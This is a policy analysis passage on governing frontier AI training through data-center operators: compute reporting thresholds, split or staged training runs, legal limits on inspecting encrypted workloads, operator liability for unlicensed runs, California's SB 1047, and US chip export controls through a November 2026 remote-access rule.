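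The order also called for cloud companies to report large training runs by foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed rules for this in January 2024. In September 2024, the department separately proposed that developers and cluster owners file quarterly reports. It hadn't issued a final version when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

The European Union's AI Act has a lower threshold: it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. About 2,900 H100s could reach this threshold in 100 days. The Act requires safety evaluations and red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) for models above this level (Rahman, 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). These duties fall on the "provider", meaning the company that develops the model or puts it on the market.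 A cloud company that only rents out the chips has no duty to report the run under these provisions.

| Rule | Threshold | Who must report or comply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, models | 10^26 operations | Developer | Revoked |
| 2023 US order, clusters | 10^20 operations per second, with fast networking | Cluster owner | Revoked |
| Commerce proposal, January 2024 | For Commerce to set | Cloud company, for foreign customers | Not final |
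| Commerce proposal, September 2024 | Based on the order's two thresholds | Developer and cluster owner | Not final when Trump revoked the order |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer or seller of the model | In force |

None of these rules required an operator to report training by customers from its own country. Under the 2023 order, American developers reported their own training runs, and the order did not specify how the government would check those reports. Heim and colleagues proposed that cloud companies also keep records on domestic customers near the threshold, so that the government could compare these records with the developers' reports. Sastry and colleagues likewise recommended reports from both cloud companies and developers.

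### A run split between clouds

A developer can stay below a reporting threshold by splitting one run among several operators, as in the earlier example with three cloud providers. Researchers call this compute structuring.

Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold makes it difficult to hide a large training run by splitting it among operators. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last one. If the threshold is slightly above what the current generation used, a developer would need more than ten operators to hide a next-generation run, and few companies have that much spare capacity.

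This argument works best for the largest runs, because a developer training a model just above the threshold would need only two operators. It also assumes that the government keeps raising the threshold as models grow, but algorithmic progress is a reason to lower it (see the section on leverage). A regulator worried about a fixed level of capability therefore can't count on the need for ten operators to deter developers.

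Network traffic might reveal a training run split across several sites, because the sites have to exchange updates and operators already meter data entering and leaving their clusters. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* suggests monitoring the volume of this data and the internet addresses it goes to. However, sites using newer training methods exchange updates less often, which makes splitting a run more practical and leaves less traffic to detect. According to the same paper, detection will probably be difficult unless cloud companies share information.

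In *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible*, Seferis and Fist propose a detection method based on what cloud companies can realistically observe, and conclude that it can catch the forms of structuring they considered. But Rahman and Tajdari point out that this depends on each company correctly classifying the work on its own machines. If three companies each run a third of the training and one mistakes its share for inference, the total will look a third smaller than it is.

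Lowering the reporting threshold would help and would require no new technology. If operators had to report runs above 10^25 FLOP, the run in that example (1.2 × 10^26 FLOP split among three clouds) would trigger three reports. To avoid reporting, the developer would have to use at least twelve clouds. The regulator could add up the reports if they all used the same identifier for the customer and its parent company. However, it would also receive more reports about smaller customers, including anyone who keeps about 2,900 H100s busy for 100 days.

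### A run in several stages

A developer might also train a model for a month with one operator, save the weights and continue with another, so neither operator would see the full total. Heim and colleagues recommend that operators track the rate of computing as well as the running total. A customer using 29,000 H100s for 30 days would reach only about 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but would reach 10^26 in 100 days at the same rate. The operator could report that rate on the first day.

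The rate is less helpful when the stages differ in size. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP for the main training run and later adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning on a smaller cluster. The model's total training compute has passed 10^26 FLOP, but the second operator has hosted only a fifth of that amount and may not know about the earlier training. The developer could also have started from a model that another company trained and released.

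Only the developer is likely to know a model's full history. A reporting rule could require customers to declare whether they are continuing to train an existing model and how much compute its earlier training used. The operator would add its own measurement to the declared amount, and the regulator could compare the declaration with earlier reports. The law would also have to say whether all stages count toward the threshold, as they do in the EU, where the threshold applies to the cumulative compute used for training. A rule that counted only the largest single run would miss a model that exceeds the threshold only when its runs are added together.

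### Heavy use that isn't training

A customer can use 10^26 FLOP without training a large model, for example by serving a popular chatbot, running scientific simulations or training many small models. The operator can't distinguish these uses from a large training run by total compute alone, so it must rely on classifying the workload and on what the customer says.

The customer could sometimes use its own records to show whether a training run had crossed the threshold. Heim and colleagues give the example of a developer showing that it had trained several small models, each below the threshold, instead of one large one. The operator would check that the dates and amounts of compute matched its measurements. It would have more trouble confirming that the models were really separate, since a developer could describe successive stages of training one model as different projects.

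Some uses of compute also fall between training and inference, such as reinforcement learning or using existing models to write training data for new ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that regulators may become unable to rely on the distinction, and that no comprehensive framework yet exists for governing the compute models use during inference.

As with identity checks, mistakes matter much less if a report only leads to a question than if it stops the work. If it stops the work, a chatbot mistaken for a training run could go offline for all its users.

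### Encrypted workloads and the US Constitution

The main legal objection is to reporting rules that require more than usage data. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), an article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, argues that the US government probably can't force cloud companies to break into their customers' encrypted work. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer confidential computing and let customers control their own encryption keys, so a rule that required these companies to inspect training data might force them to build a "backdoor", a hidden way around their own protections.

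Lu's first argument concerns the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable government searches. It normally doesn't restrict private companies, but a company that searches its customers' files mainly to help the government can count as the government's agent, and the search may then need a warrant. Courts have considered whether this applies to companies that scan files for images of child abuse. Federal law requires these companies to report such images when they find them but doesn't require them to search, so several courts have held that companies that chose to scan were acting for themselves.

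By the same reasoning, Lu thinks the January 2024 proposal would not have turned cloud companies into government agents, because it covered only training runs they knew about. That conclusion may be less secure than it seems, because the proposal treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge, which would have put some pressure on companies to look for such runs.

The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu compares encrypted data to the contents of a locked container, which courts have often protected. In 2001, the legal scholar Orin Kerr instead compared encryption to writing in code or a foreign language, which the Fourth Amendment has not traditionally protected. Lu replies that the Supreme Court has since given more weight to how people use technology, for example by requiring a warrant to search the phone of someone under arrest. No court has decided whether customers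 can reasonably expect privacy for encrypted work in the cloud.

Her other argument relies on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. Some courts have treated encryption software as speech. Lu argues that forcing a company to write decryption tools would make it express a view on privacy that contradicts its promises. She expects courts to reject a backdoor affecting all customers because it would expose a huge amount of data to find a few dangerous models. This argument is more contestable, since courts recognize that some code is purely functional. The best-known dispute, over the FBI's 2016 demand that Apple unlock a dead attacker's iPhone, ended without a ruling on the First Amendment question.

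Supporters of reporting can reply that it doesn't require the encrypted data. Heim and colleagues consider direct access to customers' code and data unacceptable, and base their proposal on billing and technical records. Lu thinks such reports are probably constitutional. In 1979, the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment didn't protect the numbers a person had dialed, because the telephone company recorded them for its own business. Records of how many chips a customer rented are similar. Requiring a company to disclose them is also unlikely to violate the First Amendment, since they are plain facts that it already collects.

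The January 2024 proposal went further by covering models whose capabilities could help with cyberattacks, which an operator can't determine from a customer's bill. Lu argues that a duty to judge what a model might do is harder to defend than a duty to report a number. A FLOP threshold doesn't require operators to make that judgment.

Very detailed measurements could raise the privacy problem again, even if nobody decrypts anything. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals from chips to recover models' design and weights, and users' text. A regulator's power sensor might also be compared to the thermal camera in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that pointing such a camera at a house was a search. That decision depended heavily on the special protection of the home, so it may not extend to a data center. A rule could reduce the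 risk by requiring the sensor to release only a label, such as "training", and delete the raw recording.

Reports about foreign customers could also conflict with other countries' privacy laws. The EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements for sending personal data to the United States. Business records about a large AI developer are less sensitive than personal data, but they may still name directors and employees. For customers in closely allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that operators report to the customer's home government, which would agree to share some of the information with the US government.

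Lu accepts that limiting reports to usage data makes them less informative. Usage data can support a threshold based on the amount of compute, but not one based on the type of training data. For example, the 2023 order set a special threshold for models trained on biological data. An operator could measure the FLOP used, but would have to rely on the developer to say whether the training data was biological.

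## Refusing or stopping an unlicensed run

Identity checks and reports don't stop a customer from continuing a run. To enforce a developer license through data centers, the law also has to say when an operator must deny or cut off access to its machines. Proposals tend to treat three different duties as one. An operator might have to refuse to start a run until the customer proves it has a license, suspend a run when a regulator orders it to, or stop a run because the operator itself thinks something is wrong.

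### Who decides, and who answers for a mistake

| Duty | Who decides | Evidence | Who should answer for a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to start without proof of a license | The regulator, by granting or denying the license | Official register, customer's verified identity, size of the order | The operator for a careless check; the regulator for a wrong entry in the register |
| Suspend on an order | A regulator or court | Reports, inspections and intelligence that the operator may never see | The government for a wrongful order; the operator for ignoring it or cutting off the wrong customer |
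| Stop on the operator's own judgment | The operator | Usage records, network traffic, the customer's answers | The operator |

Refusing to start an unlicensed run is the easiest duty to carry out, because the regulator has already made the difficult decision about whom to license. If the regulator keeps a register of licensed developers and the size of run each may carry out, an operator only has to match the customer and the order to an entry. The operator still has to decide which orders need a license. A customer that rents 29,000 H100-class chips for 100 days could use them to train a model with 10^26 FLOP or to serve a chatbot. Demanding a license from everyone who rents that much capacity would turn away chatbot companies that don't need one, but demanding it only from customers who say they are training would let a dishonest customer avoid the requirement by lying. One compromise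 is to let an unlicensed customer sign a promise not to train above the threshold, under a contract that allows the operator to suspend the account if usage data suggest otherwise.

An order to suspend a run can be based on information the operator doesn't have, such as a failed safety test or a tip from an employee. The operator needs to confirm that the order is genuine, since a forged one would be an easy way to sabotage a competitor. A good order would identify the customer and the job, specify how long the suspension lasts, and require the operator to keep the saved model and the logs. The statute should protect the operator from lawsuits for breach of contract, especially where the customer has a lease that neither side can cancel.

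An operator that acts on its own judgment has to interpret weak evidence and take the blame if it gets it wrong. As the previous section showed, classifiers that recognize training make enough errors that most of their flags could be false if hidden training is rare. Even a correct flag shows only that a customer is training something. A duty to act without an order therefore makes most sense for emergencies an operator can recognize, such as an attack on other computers from a customer's machines. In most other cases, the operator could alert the regulator and wait for an answer.

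Private enforcement also raises an accountability problem. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo describes how the law makes companies write inspection rights into their contracts and then pressure or punish business partners who break the rules. He warns that a badly designed scheme creates "an expansive area of unaccountable authority". A developer that loses its license can usually demand reasons and appeal, but if its cloud company has doubts about it, it may have only a contract claim, which could take years to resolve.

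### When gatekeepers work

Legal scholars studied such arrangements long before anyone proposed them for AI. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) describes gatekeeper liability as one kind of liability for other people's misconduct, alongside familiar cases such as accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud. Liability for other people's misconduct usually supplements penalties on the wrongdoer.

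The success of gatekeeping depends on whether penalties fail to deter the wrongdoer, whether the gatekeeper can detect the violation at a reasonable cost, whether the wrongdoer can go elsewhere, and whether the gatekeeper gains by ignoring the violation.

Penalizing wrongdoers is most clearly inadequate when they are hard to find or too poor to pay. *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* (Hamdani 2002) builds on Kraakman's framework to analyze internet providers whose customers broke the law. Many customers were anonymous, and many were teenagers or students who couldn't pay damages. A large American AI developer is neither anonymous nor poor, so the usual argument for a gatekeeper applies mainly to shell companies, foreign customers, and harms too large for any developer to pay for.

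Some violations are easier for an operator to detect than others. An operator can easily check whether a customer is on a register. It has more trouble discovering that a customer who claimed to be running a chatbot is training a model, and it has almost no way to learn that a licensed developer skipped a safety test. Hamdani found the same pattern among internet providers, which could easily block a user but whose main problem was telling legitimate activity from illegitimate activity. Under a data-center license, operators should therefore look for missing licenses and leave broken license conditions to the regulator.

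A refused customer may be able to rent from someone else. Few companies can supply 29,000 linked chips at short notice, which limits the alternatives, but a developer could also go abroad or split the run. If every operator in the country consults the same register, they will all refuse a developer without a license. But when an operator refuses a customer because it finds them suspicious, a competitor may look at the same facts and accept the business, in which case the first operator loses the revenue without preventing the run.

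Operators can profit from ignoring an unlicensed run. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the 100-day run would bring in about $139 million. A fine would have to be large to outweigh that income, whereas losing a license would put all of the operator's frontier business at risk. This threat is weaker at a site with one tenant. At Stargate Abilene, for example, Oracle would lose the site's income whether it refused OpenAI or lost its license for the site. A company-wide license would give Oracle more reason to comply.

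### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) nearly put some of these duties into law. The legislature passed it in late August. Most of the bill concerned developers, but one section applied to anyone operating a computing cluster. The bill defined a cluster by the same speed and network thresholds as President Biden's executive order, so it also would not have covered a stand-alone cluster of 29,000 H100-class chips.

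The duties began when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". For a new model, that meant more than 10^26 operations, costing over $100 million at average cloud prices. The example run would have qualified at $2 per chip-hour, but at less than about $1.44 it would have cost under $100 million and the model would not have been covered. The bill didn't specify a period over which to count the compute. A customer with 1,000 chips could train a covered model in eight years, and an operator would have had to guess whether the duties applied.

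For customers above the line, an operator would have needed written procedures to:

- record the customer's identity, business purpose, source of payment, email address and telephone number;
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- check the information and repeat the assessment each time a customer used that much compute again;
- keep the internet addresses from which the customer used or managed the machines, with dates and times;
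- keep records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to promptly shut down any resources being used to train or operate models under the customer's control.

The duties applied to both American and foreign customers, unlike the verification rules the Commerce Department proposed the same year. A corporate customer could have supplied company contact details instead of an employee's personal ones.

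The shutdown clause required operators to be able to shut down a run but gave no rule for using that ability. An operator didn't have to check whether the developer had complied with the rest of the bill, refuse a developer that hadn't, or tell the state that a large run was under way. The Attorney General could have asked a court for an injunction, and the operator would have been able to carry it out. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), stated that the bill did not create a licensing regime.

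The penalties for operators were small. An operator could have been liable for up to $50,000 for a first violation, $100,000 for later ones and $10 million in total for related violations. A $50,000 penalty is less than 0.04% of the rent from the example run. For violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill allowed penalties of up to 10% of the cost of the compute used to train the model (about $14 million for the example run), or 30% for repeat violations (about $42 million). These larger penalties seem to have been meant for developers, although the bill didn't expressly exclude operators. Damages and court orders were also available.

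### The pricing clause that disappeared

Earlier drafts of the bill would have limited an operator's freedom to choose its customers. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis of the March draft, describes a duty to publish a "transparent, uniform" price schedule for access to a computing cluster. The draft also barred operators from unlawful discrimination and "noncompetitive activity" in setting prices or granting access, but let them offer free or discounted access to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers. The clause was still in the draft the Assembly committee considered in June, but the final bill left it out.

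A duty to refuse unlicensed runs could give an operator that also develops AI an excuse to turn away competitors, so a rule to prevent this would be useful. A uniform price list seems a clumsy way to do it, because frontier developers negotiate huge contracts with custom terms. A narrower rule could require an operator to give its reasons for refusing a licensed developer and let the developer appeal to the regulator.

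The March draft would also have required operators to be able to shut down "in the event of an emergency", though the analysis doesn't specify who would decide that there was one. By June, the clause covered resources being used to train a covered model. The final version covered resources being used to train or operate any model under the customer's control, which could include a chatbot with millions of users.

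### Newsom's veto

Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) vetoed the bill on September 29. His main objection was that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even basic uses of a large model and ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

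Newsom mentioned the companies that provide computing power when he described the bill, but he did not object to their duties. The veto is therefore poor evidence that customer records or a shutdown capability were unworkable. He also rejected the view that California should leave the subject to the federal government.

His reasoning creates a difficulty for operators, because their duties depended on the same size threshold. A law based on how people use a model would give a data center much less to do, because the operator usually can't tell whether a hospital or a games company is using the finished model.

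### A lawful run cut off for a week

Suppose an operator rents 29,000 chips to a licensed developer for the 100-day run. On day 60, the operator mistakes the developer for a similarly named company whose license has expired, and it shuts off the machines. Correcting the error takes a week.

At $2 per chip-hour, the idle chips cost about $9.7 million. The developer also loses whatever it computed since it last saved the model. If it saves every hour, that is at most 29,000 chip-hours, or $58,000, and the operator could prevent this loss by giving a few minutes' warning. The delay may do more harm, particularly if a competitor releases its model first. If the operator suspends the developer's whole account, customers using its existing models also lose service.

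Here the operator should pay, because it matched the wrong company. If the register had wrongly shown the license as expired, the regulator should pay. Without a rule like this, the developer would bear the loss, and the operator and the regulator would have little financial reason to be careful.

A mistake usually costs less before the run starts, because the developer has no half-finished work to lose and the operator may be able to rent the chips to someone else for the week. This is a good reason to settle the license question when the parties sign the contract, often months before the chips are available.

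### An unlawful run let through

Now suppose the developer's license is forged and the operator never consults the register. The operator discovers the forgery on day 60, by which time the developer has used about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Shutting off the machines prevents the remaining 40% of the training only if the developer can't continue elsewhere. The developer may have saved a copy of the unfinished model outside the data center. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can transfer in under half an hour.

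Stopping the machines after day 100 may accomplish little, because the developer can run the finished model on far fewer chips in another country. A wrongful suspension costs millions of dollars but can be reversed, whereas a completed unlawful run may be impossible to undo.

Whether an operator should stop a run when in doubt depends on how likely the run is to be dangerous as well as how bad the result could be. Many unlicensed runs would probably involve a late renewal or a disagreement about whether the model was covered, and would harm nobody. A short suspension with a deadline for the regulator's decision suits this uncertainty better than outright cancellation. Suspending use of the 29,000 chips for three days would cost about $4 million.

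### Why strict liability leads to too many refusals

Lawmakers could make operators strictly liable for unlicensed runs they host, so that operators would pay for any resulting harm however careful they had been. Economists often favor strict liability for people who cause harm directly, because it makes them take into account all the harm they cause. Hamdani argues that it works badly for intermediaries, because they would pay for all the harm but receive only part of the benefit from the activity they might block.

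In a simple example with invented figures, a 100-day run is worth $500 million in total: $30 million in profit for the operator, $300 million for the developer and $170 million for the people who will use the model. If the run is unlawful, it causes $10 billion of harm. The operator thinks the run is unlawful with probability p.

Society gains from the run if p × $10 billion < $500 million, so p must be below 5%.

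The operator gains if p × $10 billion < $30 million, so p must be below 0.3%.

If the operator puts the chance at 1%, its expected liability is $100 million and it refuses, even though the expected benefit to everyone combined exceeds the expected harm by $400 million. It would turn away any customer for whom it puts the chance between 0.3% and 5%, although hosting that customer would be worthwhile. A new company without a track record could easily fall into this range.

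The operator could instead charge the developer extra for taking the risk, or ask it to promise to cover any losses. Some scholars think bargaining and competition of this kind would largely solve the problem. Hamdani replies that negotiation costs and poor information often prevent it, to a degree that varies from market to market. Frontier contracts are few, large and slowly negotiated, so bargaining should work better for them than for home internet service. But a start-up can't credibly promise to pay $10 billion, and established developers would find it easier to reassure an operator. (Banks have dropped whole groups of customers as too risky for similar reasons.)

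Strict liability could send the riskiest customers to the operators least able to pay for the damage. A small cloud company with $600 million in assets would go bankrupt long before it paid $10 billion, so it might accept a customer that Microsoft would refuse.

Hamdani proposes several alternatives, one of which is to keep strict liability but reduce the penalty. In the example, a penalty of $600 million would make the operator refuse at 5%, the threshold that is best for society. This requires the regulator to know the operator's share of the benefit, and Hamdani thinks it works only where the intermediary loses money whenever it blocks something. A data center usually does, but if another customer is waiting for the chips, the operator loses almost nothing by refusing, and even a small penalty may make it too cautious.

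He also suggests that the state decide how much checking is enough. A regulator could list the steps in advance, or courts could hold operators liable only for negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care. If a proper check cost $200,000, the operator would carry it out to avoid liability and could then host the customer despite a 1% risk. Written rules seem better suited to license checks than negligence, because operators would have almost no earlier court cases from which to learn what reasonable care requires.

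A legal safe harbor would protect operators that followed the listed steps, but the statute would still need to state the duty. CircleID's *Governing Through Liability*, a commentary on the copyright case *Cox v. Sony*, explains that failing to qualify for a safe harbor doesn't by itself make an internet provider liable. If a licensing law contained only a safe harbor, an operator that skipped every check might not have broken any rule.

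The law also has to treat wrongly stopping a run and wrongly hosting one consistently. If operators are immune for the first but face huge penalties for the second, they will stop too many runs, even under a negligence rule. Immunity makes sense for an operator that follows an official order or the register, but much less for one that acts on a suspicion it never investigated.

### Developers that own the data center

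All of this assumes that the operator and the developer are separate companies, which isn't true when Google, Meta or SpaceXAI trains on its own group's machines. Meta would check its own license at its Prometheus cluster, as it would under Microsoft's blueprint. It is unlikely to be mistaken about whether it has a license, and the check wouldn't stop it if it decided to break the law.

An order to suspend the run would still be a check on Meta, because the decision would come from outside the company. But Meta would control both the means of stopping the run and the records showing whether it had stopped. If the duty relied on the operator's own judgment, Meta would have better information than an outside provider, since its staff could examine the model and the test results. But those staff work for the company that wants the run to finish.

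A statute can easily miss a company that trains on its own cluster. SB 1047's operator duties applied when "a customer" used the machines, and such a company has no obvious customer. It would still have had a developer's duties, including the ability to shut down its own training, but no second company would have had to check on it.

An operator that owns part of the developer falls in between. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. In the example above, an operator that also owned a fifth of the developer would receive $60 million of the developer's gain as well as its own $30 million profit. Under strict liability, its threshold for refusing a run would rise from 0.3% to 0.9%, which would reduce excessive refusals. But the investment would also triple what the operator stands to lose by stopping an unlawful run. If penalties were weak, it would have more reason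 to let the run continue than an operator with no stake in the developer.

These cloud providers also develop competing models, which might tempt them to refuse or delay a customer's run. Google, for instance, is an investor in Anthropic and one of its suppliers, so it would benefit from Anthropic's success, but it also competes with Anthropic and would gain if it failed. A regulator therefore couldn't safely assume that Google would be too strict or too lenient.

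### Who could check on them

Legal separation is meant to remove the conflict of interest. The mildest version would put a developer's data centers in a subsidiary with its own managers. That would create a clear record of who asked for compute and who approved it, but both companies would still have the same owners. Forcing the developer to sell its data centers would go further, but an independent operator with one tenant would still depend on that tenant for all its income. The sale would also disrupt companies that design their chips, networks and models together.

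Separation can also help a company avoid penalties by leaving liability with a subsidiary that has few assets. SB 1047 would have required courts to hold all affiliated companies responsible if they had deliberately and unreasonably structured themselves to limit liability and this would have frustrated the penalties. A licensing law that required separation would need a similar clause.

Duties on chip suppliers would give enforcement responsibilities to a company that doesn't run the cluster. Nvidia, for example, could be required to report large deliveries and refuse to supply unlicensed sites. The reports would show the regulator how much capacity a developer had, and the refusals could slow its expansion, but neither would stop a run on chips already installed. The duties would also be less useful for Google, which designs its own chips, so they would have to fall on its manufacturing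 partners. Suppliers would also have a financial incentive to overlook violations by a customer that buys hundreds of thousands of chips.

Outside auditors could check things that chip counts don't measure, such as whether a developer followed its safety procedures. SB 1047 would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and assessed the developer's internal controls, and the Attorney General could have asked for the full report. But an annual audit couldn't stop a 100-day run that began and ended between visits. The developer would also have chosen and paid its own auditor, giving the auditor a reason to keep the client happy. The regulator could address both problems by assigning auditors and placing them on site during large runs, but this would cost more.

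Reporting directly to the state seems the most useful way to detect an unlicensed run. The regulator could own meters on the cluster's power supply, and perhaps its network, that automatically sent it readings to compare with the runs the developer had declared. If the cluster appeared to be training while no approved run was under way, the regulator could ask about it that day. Gargiulo and Kulp's power sensor suggests how this might work, although they tested it on a single chip. Employees could provide information that meters can't. SB 1047 would have protected staff of developers and their contractors who reported violations or unreasonable risks to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner.

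A regulator that detects an unlicensed run on a developer's own machines still has to ask the developer to turn them off. Large daily fines, a court order and the threat of losing the developer license would persuade most companies. If one refused, the regulator might have to turn to whoever supplied the building or the electricity. Cutting the power would also stop every other service at the site, so the regulator would first need to consider possible disruption to critical infrastructure, as SB 1047 would have required developers to do before a full shutdown. The regulator could reduce this problem by requiring licensed developers to build their clusters so that an inspector could watch staff shut down the training machines separately and confirm that they stayed off.

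## Export controls that already license data centers

The United States already requires some data centers to get permission before they rent computing power to certain customers. Export law imposes this requirement to keep American chips from strengthening China and other rivals. Officials don't review whether the models trained on those chips are safe, but they have had to settle many of the questions a safety regulator would face, such as how to identify a customer, where to set a threshold and what to do about capacity spread across several sites.

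The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need an export license. Its rules also cover many foreign-made goods that depend on American technology, including Nvidia chips made in Taiwan, and still apply after a chip arrives abroad. BIS can penalize a company that runs a cluster in Norway and stop it from getting more chips, but it can't switch off the cluster.

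### Preapproved data centers in 2024

By late 2023, American suppliers needed a license to send advanced AI chips to more than 40 countries, including Saudi Arabia, Vietnam and Kazakhstan, according to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023). BIS would normally approve shipments to countries not under an American arms embargo, but a data center there might still have to wait for a separate license each time it bought equipment.

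In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended an existing program for trusted foreign buyers to data centers. Under its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), which took effect on October 2, BIS would examine a data center once, and American suppliers could then ship to it under a general authorization. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that the host country's government also had to promise that the technology would be "safe and secure". Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export license exception expanded*, a law firm's summary, adds that the data center had to meet strict physical and cybersecurity requirements.

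This program was close to the data-center license Microsoft had proposed the year before, with prior approval and entry tests based mainly on security, but it was voluntary. A data center that never applied could still get chips through individual licenses, and one that lost its status could keep operating, though getting chips would be less convenient.

### The tiers of the AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a much broader plan, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a license to export advanced chips to any country, as Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* (2025) explains. Exceptions divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain,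 Japan and Taiwan, would have had few limits. BIS would normally have refused licenses for arms-embargoed countries such as China. Most countries fell between these two groups, and each would have had a cap on how much computing power it could import.

An operator could avoid the caps by getting one of two kinds of trusted status. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could apply for "universal" status, which let them build in most of the world without separate licenses. In return, they had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. American companies also had to keep half of their AI computing power in the United States. Companies based in the middle tier could apply for "national" status, which covered one country at a time and allowed the equivalent of about 320,000 advanced chips over two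 years.

Each year, small buyers could get chips totaling up to 26.9 million TPP (total processing performance, the measure of chip power used in export rules) without a license. The White House described that amount as roughly 1,700 advanced GPUs. The rule also restricted exports of unpublished weights for models trained with at least 10^26 operations.

For a large operator with sites in several countries, trusted status would have worked much like a data-center license. An operator that broke the conditions could have lost the status and, with it, much of its ability to expand abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI* describes these conditions as "safety and security mitigations", but they mostly concerned keeping chips and weights away from unauthorized users. An operator could have met all of them while hosting a developer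 that had never tested its models for dangerous abilities.

Most companies had until May 15, 2025 to comply, and operators with trusted status would have had to meet baseline security requirements from January 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced days before the May deadline that it would not enforce the rule.

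### From May 2025 to November 2026

BIS replaced the rule with guidance to exporters on how to spot suspicious buyers. The guidance told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts, and warned that they might need a license if they knew a cloud company would train AI models for Chinese weapons or military-intelligence programs. This warning depended on a model's purpose as well as the customer's nationality, but a supplier that knew nothing about the training faced little legal risk.

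The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, unenforced, for another 18 months. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's client alert, says this left companies unsure which parts still applied.

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for licenses to sell some chips to China. The conditions included rigorous know-your-customer checks by the recipient, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips remotely. They also capped total shipments of each product to China and Macau at half the volume sold for use in the United States.

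Chinese companies could also get computing power by renting it from data centers in other countries, as ByteDance did from Nscale in Norway. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a commentary by export lawyers in the National Law Review, reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of advanced American chips. Many of the data centers there served Chinese customers, and some chips were probably smuggled onward.

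### The rule of November 2026

BIS released an interim final rule on this kind of renting on November 15, 2026, and it took effect four days later. Companies must follow the rule while BIS is still collecting comments on it. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed BIS to issue it. ("Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for what most people call AI.) "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

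The main provision is section 744.24 of the Export Administration Regulations. It requires a license to send advanced chips, or servers containing them, to a foreign data center if the sender knows that the data center gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These companies, called covered companies in this section of the report, have their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or one of 22 arms-embargoed countries, including China, Russia and Iran. BIS decides applications case by case, and none of the usual license exceptions apply.

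Because the parent's headquarters counts, the rule closes the gap that the earlier KYC proposals left for subsidiaries such as ByteDance's in Singapore.

### How much computing power is 12 million TPP?

A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers. Both precisions give a TPP of 15,832, so operators don't have to know which one a customer uses. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the TPPs of all the relevant chips.

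BIS did not translate the limit into numbers of chips, but National Law Review's commentary did:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Nvidia GB300 rack (72 chips) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is very small by the standards of frontier AI. A 100-day training run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 38 times as many, or 29,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. At the same utilization, 758 H100s would take about 38 days to perform 10^24 operations, just over a year for 10^25 and more than ten years for 10^26. At Colossus 1's power use per chip, they would draw about 1 megawatt, a tenth of the level in the 2025 guidance. Renting them at $2 per chip-hour would cost about $13 million a year.

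ByteDance's 2,304 B200s in Norway total about 83 million TPP, nearly seven times the limit. The limit is also less than half of what the Diffusion Rule would have let a small buyer import in a year, although the two aren't quite comparable, because the limit applies to the capacity that covered companies can use, while the Diffusion Rule's figure applies to a year's shipments.

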